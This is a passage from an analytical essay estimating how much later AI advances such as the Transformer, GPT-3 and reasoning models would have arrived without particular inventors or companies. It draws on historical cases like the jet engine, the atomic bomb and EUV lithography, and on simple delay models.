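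Mamba makes it hard to argue that only a Transformer could use a lot of compute well. But its date is weak evidence of when it would have arrived in a world without Transformers, just as the dates of later steam turbines are weak evidence about a world without Parsons. Mamba's designers had Transformers to compare it against, years of experience in training large models, and a well-funded field. Without these, they might have developed it later, or they might have developed it earlier because far more people would have been working on recurrent networks. The 2016 and 2017 papers at least show that some people were already working on the right problem.

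### How large was the gain?

A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the benefit of a better algorithm. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated this gain for the Transformer in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected published results from 2012 to 2023 for 103 Transformers and 127 other language models, most of them recurrent. They fitted a formula that predicts each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its size, training data and date. Then they let the formula give Transformers a different loss from the other models.

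A Transformer's loss was typically 4.6% lower. Because lowering loss through compute alone takes a large increase in compute, this difference was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms produced a total gain of about 20,000-fold over nine years. On a logarithmic scale, a sevenfold gain is about a fifth of that, or nearly two years of progress, with a confidence interval of about one to three and a half years.

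If the Transformer had drastically changed the rate of progress, models should have improved faster after its introduction. Ho and colleagues found a marked speed-up when they split their data at the start of 2017, but only slight ones when they used other years from 2016 to 2020. They did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic change, though they had too little data to rule out a smaller one. They also didn't control for how much text a model could process at once, and Transformers may do better with long texts.

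In their formula, loss falls with size and data at the same rate for every design. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained LSTMs with up to 11 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million on the same web text, tuned each design separately, and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss.

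The LSTM needed 6.28 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which is equivalent to choosing among 200 equally likely pieces of text. At a loss of 4.4, or about 80 choices, it needed 26 times as much. Most of the advantage came from the original design. At the higher loss, the LSTM still needed 4.69 times as much compute as a Transformer without four later refinements.

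The gain grows because the two designs improve at different rates. Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves of the form

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. They found an α of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The compute-equivalent gain is then proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. Extrapolated to the largest training runs they considered for 2025, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers was worth 846-fold.

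The two studies agree fairly well on small models. Most of the difference between them comes from extrapolating the curves over a more than 100,000-fold range of compute, where small errors in α matter a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, their estimate of the total gain from all algorithms by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. They also acknowledge that hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs and that better settings might narrow the gap.

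Researchers in 2017 already had LSTMs with attention and ConvS2S, so a plain LSTM is also the wrong comparison for judging what would have happened without the Transformer. ConvS2S needed about three times as much compute as the smaller Transformer to reach a lower score on English-to-German translation. The Transformer's lead over the best available alternative must have been smaller than its lead over a plain LSTM, and nobody has measured how that smaller lead changes at large scale. The results support part of Gwern's argument, because they suggest that a giant LSTM would have been a terrible investment. But within the range tested, LSTMs kept improving with more compute, though more slowly than Transformers.

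### From the size of a gain to a delay

A 1,000-fold improvement brings progress forward by only a month if somebody else would have found it a month later. People often overlook this and infer a long delay from a large gain alone. The delay without the Transformer depends on two numbers: d, the number of years before an equally good substitute would have appeared, and G, the gain in years, meaning how long ordinary progress would take to produce the same improvement.

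Consider something that AI could first do t years after June 2017. In a world without the Transformer, researchers could catch up through ordinary progress, which takes G years, or wait for the substitute, which takes d − t. They would do whichever came first, so the setback is

min(G, d − t)

and it is zero once t reaches d. It can therefore never be larger than the smaller of G and d.

The estimate by Ho and colleagues makes G about 2. If d is 1, the setback starts at one year and ends by June 2018. If d is 4, a system from 2018 would have arrived two years late and one from mid-2020 a year late, while systems from mid-2021 onwards would have arrived on time. The larger gains found by Gundlach and colleagues change this less than one might expect. At the scale of the first Transformers, their curves give a gain of about 91-fold over an LSTM. Compute for the largest models grew about 4.2-fold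 a year, so compute growth alone would make up that difference in about three years.

| Setback in years for a system that appeared in | June 2017 | June 2018 | June 2019 | June 2020 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1, G = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d = 4, G = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| d = 4, G = 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When d is 1, even an 846-fold gain would leave the first row unchanged, because the size of the gain matters only if the substitute would have been slow to arrive.

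There are reasons to think the Transformer would not have arrived much later without its inventors. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from an AI research organisation, points out that an improvement whose value grows with compute gets easier to notice the longer it goes undiscovered. In 2026, even a badly built Transformer might beat an LSTM 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold, and nobody would miss that. This assumes that people would still have been running experiments on that scale, which Gwern doubted. But the advantage also shows up in small models. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips, which many university laboratories could have managed. Given how many teams were trying to train on text in parallel by 2017, one to three years seems reasonable for d, though this is only a guess.

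Someone who takes Christiano's side would put d near the low end of that range and would also lower G, because the right comparison is with an LSTM that already has attention. G also falls if compute keeps growing while algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that compute doubled about every six months. Together, that growth and the rate of algorithmic progress they estimate would make up a sevenfold gain in about ten months.

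Gwern would raise d and reject the assumption that ordinary progress continues. If recurrent networks disappoint and companies stop buying compute, there is little ordinary progress to close the gap, and G becomes very long. The setback might then outlast the arrival of the substitute. If compute had grown twofold a year for four years instead of 4.2-fold, the largest models would have had about a nineteenth of their actual compute, and they would have stayed about two years behind even after growth returned to its normal rate. If the slow growth had lasted only one year (d = 1), the lasting setback would have been about six months.

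Companies might have closed that gap quickly. Chips would probably have kept improving to serve other customers. A company that saw a substitute for the Transformer working could therefore have bought several years' worth of extra compute at once, if it had the money and could get enough chips. How long the Transformer's absence mattered would then have depended on how soon somebody was willing to pay for a very large model.

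## Does the pattern hold when an attempt costs hundreds of millions of dollars?

Merton's condition for inevitability was that enough competent people be working on a problem. It was easy to meet with the Transformer, since anyone with eight graphics chips could try the design overnight, but few organisations can pay for an attempt that costs half a billion dollars. Merton thought science had produced so many multiples partly because funding was scarce and thinly spread, which left many scientists working on the same problem without knowing it. The leading AI companies have instead concentrated money on a scale he had no reason to consider.

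### The same effort in fewer hands

Suppose one field has twenty teams, each with a discovery rate of 5% a year, and another has three teams at 33% each. The combined rate is about 1 a year in both fields, so the first success takes about a year on average. But removing the winning team would delay the discovery by an average of 1.05 years in the field of twenty and 1.5 years in the field of three. The table uses the earlier delay formulas and keeps the combined rate at 1 a year.

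| Teams | Rate of each team, per year | Years added by losing the winner | Years added by losing one team at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | No substitute | No substitute |

Reducing the number of teams from twenty to three has surprisingly little effect on the delay caused by losing a team already known to have won. It matters much more when the team's success is still uncertain. Losing such a team delays the advance by 19 days in a field of twenty and by six months in a field of three. If there is only one team, nobody else can take over, however productive that team was.

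These figures assume that three big teams achieve as much as twenty small ones. Merton worried about a different case, in which a funder cuts the number of teams without strengthening the rest. If seventeen of the twenty teams close and the other three stay at 5%, the first success takes nearly seven years on average, and losing the winner adds another ten. So how concentration affects the delay depends on whether the surviving teams get the money and staff of those that closed, as they largely have in AI.

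### Jet engines, atomic bombs and chip-making machines

The jet engine became expensive only after it worked. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, patented a design in 1930 and let the patent lapse in 1935 because he couldn't afford the £5 renewal fee. His company started in 1936 with £2,000 from an investment bank. In Germany, the physicist Hans von Ohain had his own design and the support of the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel. Both men had an experimental engine running in 1937. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* treats the two inventions as independent, which is the usual view, although Whittle's patent had been public for several years.

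Von Ohain's engine first powered an aircraft in August 1939, and Whittle's in May 1941. Both governments kept the work secret, so neither man heard of the other's success and stopped. The 21-month gap is therefore a fairly reliable estimate of how much later the first jet flight would have come without von Ohain. Jet fighters depended on him even less, since the engine in Germany's Messerschmitt 262 came from a different team, at Junkers, and British and German jets both entered combat in the summer of 1944.

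The atomic bomb, which cost the United States about $2 billion by the end of 1945, fits the pattern much less neatly. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within about two years physicists in Germany, Britain, France, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan had all considered using it in a weapon. The idea was clearly a multiple. But the German army cut back its programme in 1942 because it had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Japan's efforts stayed small. During the war, only the United States paid for the enormous factories required, partly because a British committee had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

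The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. It was a copy of the American plutonium bomb, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had described to Soviet intelligence. A common estimate is that spying saved Soviet scientists a year or two. They probably gained more from Hiroshima, which proved that a bomb would work and led Stalin to treat the project as an emergency. Earlier, in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, which suggested that their work had become secret, and he wrote to Stalin about it.

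So the four-year gap is poor evidence of how long the bomb would have taken without the Manhattan Project. A Soviet government rebuilding after the war, with no stolen plans and no proof that a bomb could work, might have waited many more years to spend the money. The bomb would surely have come eventually, but I know of no good reason to expect it before the 1950s.

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, or EUV, is the closest of these cases to a true singleton. It prints the finest features on computer chips, using light with about a fourteenth the wavelength that previous machines used. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the beam with mirrors instead of lenses. It produces the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines.

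Here too, more than one group had the idea. Hiroo Kinoshita projected images with EUV light in Japan in the mid-1980s, and American laboratories were soon also working on it. ASML's Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon took part in EUV research, and Nikon built a test machine before giving up. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006. In 2012 three of its largest customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, agreed to help pay for the work, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV only around 2019.

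Nikon's withdrawal can support either side. Perhaps the problem was so hard that only one company could solve it. Or perhaps the industry would pay for only one solution, and customers might have funded Nikon if ASML had not existed. Under the second explanation, EUV looks like a forestalled multiple that would otherwise have arrived some years later. Chipmakers could also have made further progress with the older light by exposing each chip several times. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the chip behind much AI training in the early 2020s, without EUV. Later chips made this way would have cost more and improved more slowly.

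### Who can pay for a frontier model

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, released in July 2025. The training took the equivalent of 246 million hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, at about $2 an hour. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to track the record cost of a training run, and finds that it rose about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. Training costs for the most compute-intensive models have risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

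The final training run is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which draws partly on the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, finds that most of the compute developers buy for research goes to experiments, failed runs and other work. If xAI followed the same pattern, the research behind a $490 million run would have used more than $1 billion worth of compute, though some of that would have served other models too. Total budgets are larger still. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company, which develops the Claude models, spent $433 million in all of 2023.

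Counting the organisations that could pay is harder, and the number depends on what "could" means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all trained models at or near this scale. Microsoft and Amazon have the money, as do ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in China. That makes about ten companies, not counting governments. The Chinese companies face American limits on the chips they can buy, and have less income from AI to justify the expense. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that in October 2026 the six leading Chinese AI firms earned about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Perhaps five to eight organisations have the money, chips and experienced staff.

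Counting models would overstate how many companies can make an attempt at this scale, because several models will come from the same company. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data to use more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, and expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. But it projects more than 200 by 2030, so many more companies may soon be able to afford a run that only a handful can afford today.

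### GPT-3 and the decision to spend

An expensive advance needs an idea, a demonstration and somebody willing to pay before anyone knows whether the idea works. These can have different histories. Many people had the idea for the atomic bomb, but only one government paid for the demonstration. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described in May 2020, is a useful case because OpenAI made an unusual decision to pay for it, at a price that was not unusual.

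The idea was that a language model would keep improving predictably if it had more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), more text and more compute. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published curves showing this for several kinds of network in December 2017, and OpenAI published its own for Transformers in January 2020. Companies were already building larger models. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, Google's T5 had 11 billion that October, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion in February 2020, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3.

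Fortune (2024) cites an estimate by the cloud company Lambda that training GPT-3 would have cost more than $4.6 million, which dozens of companies could have paid. Google had already used about a tenth as much compute on T5, and the rest would have been a trivial expense for it. OpenAI trusted the scaling curves enough to use about ten times as much compute as T5 on a model with no obvious customer, and other companies apparently did not.

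Extending the trend in model size gives one estimate of how much later a model as large as GPT-3 would have arrived without OpenAI. The largest language models grew about elevenfold in the year before February 2020. Another year at that pace would have produced a model of GPT-3's size in early 2021, roughly nine months after GPT-3 appeared. In June 2020, a month after GPT-3, Google posted a translation model with 600 billion parameters, which its researchers must have started before they knew about GPT-3. The translation model used only a small part of its network for each word and needed far less compute than GPT-3, but it shows that others were willing to build on a very large scale.

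Nine months may be too short, because OpenAI had helped create the trend. GPT-2 was its model, and Microsoft had become its partner in 2019. With a bigger translation model, people might also have missed GPT-3's most surprising ability, performing a new task after seeing a few examples. The models of similar size that came out in 2021, from Huawei, Naver, DeepMind and others, can't settle the matter because their developers had all read about GPT-3. A range of nine months to two years seems fair.

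### What rivals learn from an announcement

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever leads to success. It also published a chart showing that o1's mathematics scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

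On 20 January 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released R1 and Kimi k1.5, two models that roughly matched o1 in mathematics. Both teams had rewarded their model mainly for reaching correct final answers, and both reported that they didn't need some of the more elaborate methods that outsiders had suspected behind o1. Neither team could have copied the other's paper, because the two came out on the same day. So once o1 existed, an open account of how to build such a model would have appeared that January even if only one of the two companies had been working on it.

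Without OpenAI, the world might not have had such a model that January. The two teams knew from o1 that the approach worked, that it involved reinforcement learning, and that long chains of reasoning were worth paying for. They were in much the same position as Hancock with his sample of Goodyear's rubber. An announcement can also quickly change a company's priorities, since a manager who had refused to fund a risky project may now demand it.

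The dates can be very misleading. Suppose a rival working alone would have needed a year on average to produce a reasoning model, and OpenAI's announcement tripled its discovery rate. The rival would then finish four months after the announcement, on average. Someone who took those four months as the delay without OpenAI would underestimate it by a factor of three. If the rival would never have tried without the announcement, the error would have no limit.

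Work from before September 2024 is better evidence, because rivals could not yet have learned anything from o1. In February 2024, DeepSeek published a small mathematics model trained with an early version of the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1. The training modestly raised the model's score on a set of competition problems, from 47% to 52%. That July, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, a system that used reinforcement learning to write formal proofs, had helped it reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. So at least two serious rivals were already pursuing related ideas. Without OpenAI, a delay of six to eighteen months seems more plausible than four months or several years, though this is a guess.

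OpenAI and DeepSeek also disagree about whether DeepSeek copied more directly. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied having trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI, but accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model may have contained some text generated by OpenAI's models.

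Imitating a reasoning model cost far less than hundreds of millions of dollars. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the final training run of the underlying model. These figures leave out experiments and staff, and OpenAI presumably spent far more finding out what worked. But because imitation cost so little, the quick appearance of R1 and Kimi k1.5 can't show how soon a second company would repeat a demonstration that costs $500 million every time.

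### A history without the safety-minded companies

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, has imagined what might have happened if nobody outside science fiction had taken advanced AI seriously. In his story, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist, because their founders all talked about the dangers of such AI. Google still produces the Transformer, because it makes translation cheaper. Starting in 2021, cloud companies sell weak language models as a dull business product, and they see no reason to make them much larger.

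In Manheim's story, a model with the training compute of GPT-3.5 arrives only in 2025, about three years late. Models the size of GPT-4 follow in 2026, but cost millions of dollars instead of a hundred million because chips have improved. Companies then discover how much they gain from scale, spend billions, and have nearly caught up with the fastest forecasts for our world by 2028. Manheim admits that a story isn't evidence. He wrote it to challenge the assumption that the history of AI could hardly have gone differently, and to suggest that a late start might lead to faster progress afterwards.

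A commenter thought the difference would be much smaller, and that without the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, both early and influential voices on the dangers of AI, progress in 2025 would be perhaps six months to a year behind. The commenter argued that chess computers, science fiction and steadily improving chips had already made thinking machines a familiar idea. Yudkowsky had helped connect founders with investors, but in the commenter's view many other people were looking for similar opportunities and would have found one another a little later. Manheim replied that useful technologies can stall when nobody is excited about them, as solar power did for a couple of decades, and doubted that Microsoft and Facebook would have concentrated on language models.

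The commenter and Manheim disagree partly because they imagine removing different things. The commenter removes two thinkers and expects somebody else to found companies much like the real ones. Manheim removes three companies and their successors, which also removes most of the people who might have built a replacement for any one of those companies. A delay of six months to a year is a reasonable guess if only the two thinkers are removed, but it looks too short if the companies and their successors are.

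Google's record supports both of them. Google had the Transformer, its own chips and, by 2021, a fluent chatbot called LaMDA, so the technology didn't depend on the companies that Manheim removes. But Google kept LaMDA from the public until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and investment surged only after ChatGPT showed how many people wanted a chatbot. Without OpenAI, that demand could easily have gone undiscovered for another year or two.

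The rapid catch-up in Manheim's scenario is less convincing than the slow start. It requires chips to keep improving without the AI companies that paid for much of the improvement. He assumes that gaming, cryptocurrency and other uses provide the demand instead. He also imagines that regulatory pressure leads ASML to license EUV to several other companies, which lets manufacturers expand quickly once AI companies want more chips. If ASML had remained the only supplier, the catch-up would probably have taken longer.

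### Why five laboratories may count for fewer

Some of the large AI companies have shared origins. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's original founders, founded xAI in 2023. If nobody had started OpenAI in 2015, three of today's five leading American developers might not exist. Other companies might have taken their place, but nobody can say which.

They also depend on the same few suppliers. Most buy chips from Nvidia. Google designs its own, but TSMC manufactures both companies' chips, using machines from ASML. An accident at TSMC could delay every laboratory at once. But if all five are waiting for the same new chips, losing one laboratory causes little delay, as with the five teams waiting for a battery. The other four can also buy the chips that laboratory would have bought.

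A more serious problem is that companies may copy one another's bets. Suppose a field has three possible methods, each with an independent 50% chance of working. If three companies each try a different one, there is a 12.5% chance that all three fail. If they all follow the market leader and try the same one, that chance is 50%. AI companies watch one another closely and hire one another's staff, so they may well neglect the same good idea. Many competent people made that mistake in the 2000s, when hardly anyone pursued the old neural-network ideas.

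On the other hand, hundreds of researchers at a modern laboratory test ideas on small models, and only the most promising ideas reach an expensive run. Five such companies might try more ideas than fifty university groups did ten years earlier. They should therefore make discoveries at a high rate, so losing any one company would cause a shorter delay.

Secrecy probably hides many duplicates. Companies now publish few of their training methods, so two of them can make the same advance without any historian finding out. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced, two days apart, that experimental language models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The announcements coincided because of the competition's date, but each company had developed its model privately, without describing the work to the other. Secrecy should also make duplicates more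 common, because companies that don't know a rival has succeeded keep working on the same problem.

Two mathematical results from 2026 offer a glimpse of this hidden duplication. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that the company used about 10,000 AI agents and spent "millions of dollars". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been doing closely related work, and in November they released a proof of breakdown without the outside force in OpenAI's version. The efforts were not fully independent, because OpenAI started after hearing rumours of a rival's success. Buckmaster also questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction learned from the pair's unpublished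 work. OpenAI denied looking at their data, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. The second case looks more clearly independent. On 23 November Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 that certain algebraic calculations have no efficient method. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI released its own computer-checked proof a few hours later. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought that the techniques looked similar, but the two papers prove different numerical bounds, and Zhang (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a Chinese news report, notes differences at key steps. OpenAI could hardly have copied, reworked and checked such a proof in a few hours, though it may have hurried to publish one it already had. These are advances in mathematics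 rather than in AI, and they cost far less than training the models that made them, but they show that two leading laboratories can be close enough in ability to solve the same hard problem at almost the same time.

Investors also fund whatever looks promising. Hutcheson, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. If so, investors would probably pay another company to repeat most advances whose value they could already see. They would be much less likely to fund the first demonstration of an unpopular idea. The amount they invested in language models after ChatGPT was not available to someone who wanted to build one in 2018.

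### A delay estimate for one expensive run

Suppose that in 2026 a company spends $500 million showing that a new method of training models works at full scale. Estimating how much later this would have been shown without that company requires several assumptions.

- Four other companies have enough money, chips and staff to try.
- All four already know the idea, so nobody has to invent it again.
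- Without the demonstration, each company decides to fund an attempt at a rate of 0.25 a year, or once every four years on average. A company whose attempt fails can try again.
- Each attempt has a two-thirds chance of success. The idea does work, so a failure means that the company made mistakes or gave up too soon.
- The companies decide independently, and their rates stay constant.

Each rival then starts about 0.17 successful attempts a year (0.25 × 2/3). Four rivals together start 0.67 a year, so the average delay is 1/0.67 years, or 18 months. Training time doesn't add to this delay, because a rival that had already started would be partway through when the first company finished.

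Costs fall, however, so more companies will be able to try later. Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress works out to about threefold a year. At that pace, a $500 million run would cost about $56 million after two years, even if chips got no cheaper. If ten more companies can afford it from then on and are just as willing to fund it, the average delay drops to 15 months.

The least certain number is the rate at which rivals would have funded the idea without seeing it work. The table changes only that.

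| Each company's funding rate | Average delay with four rivals | Average delay if ten more can try after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year (a popular idea) | 9 months | 9 months |
| 0.25 a year | 18 months | 15 months |
| 0.1 a year (an unpopular idea) | 45 months | 26 months |

For a popular idea, the ten newcomers make little difference, because one of the original four companies will usually have succeeded before they can afford to try. For an unpopular idea, falling costs shorten the delay by more than a year and a half. But if all fourteen companies took their view of the idea from the same few experts, the newcomers would add very little, and the delay could stay close to four years.
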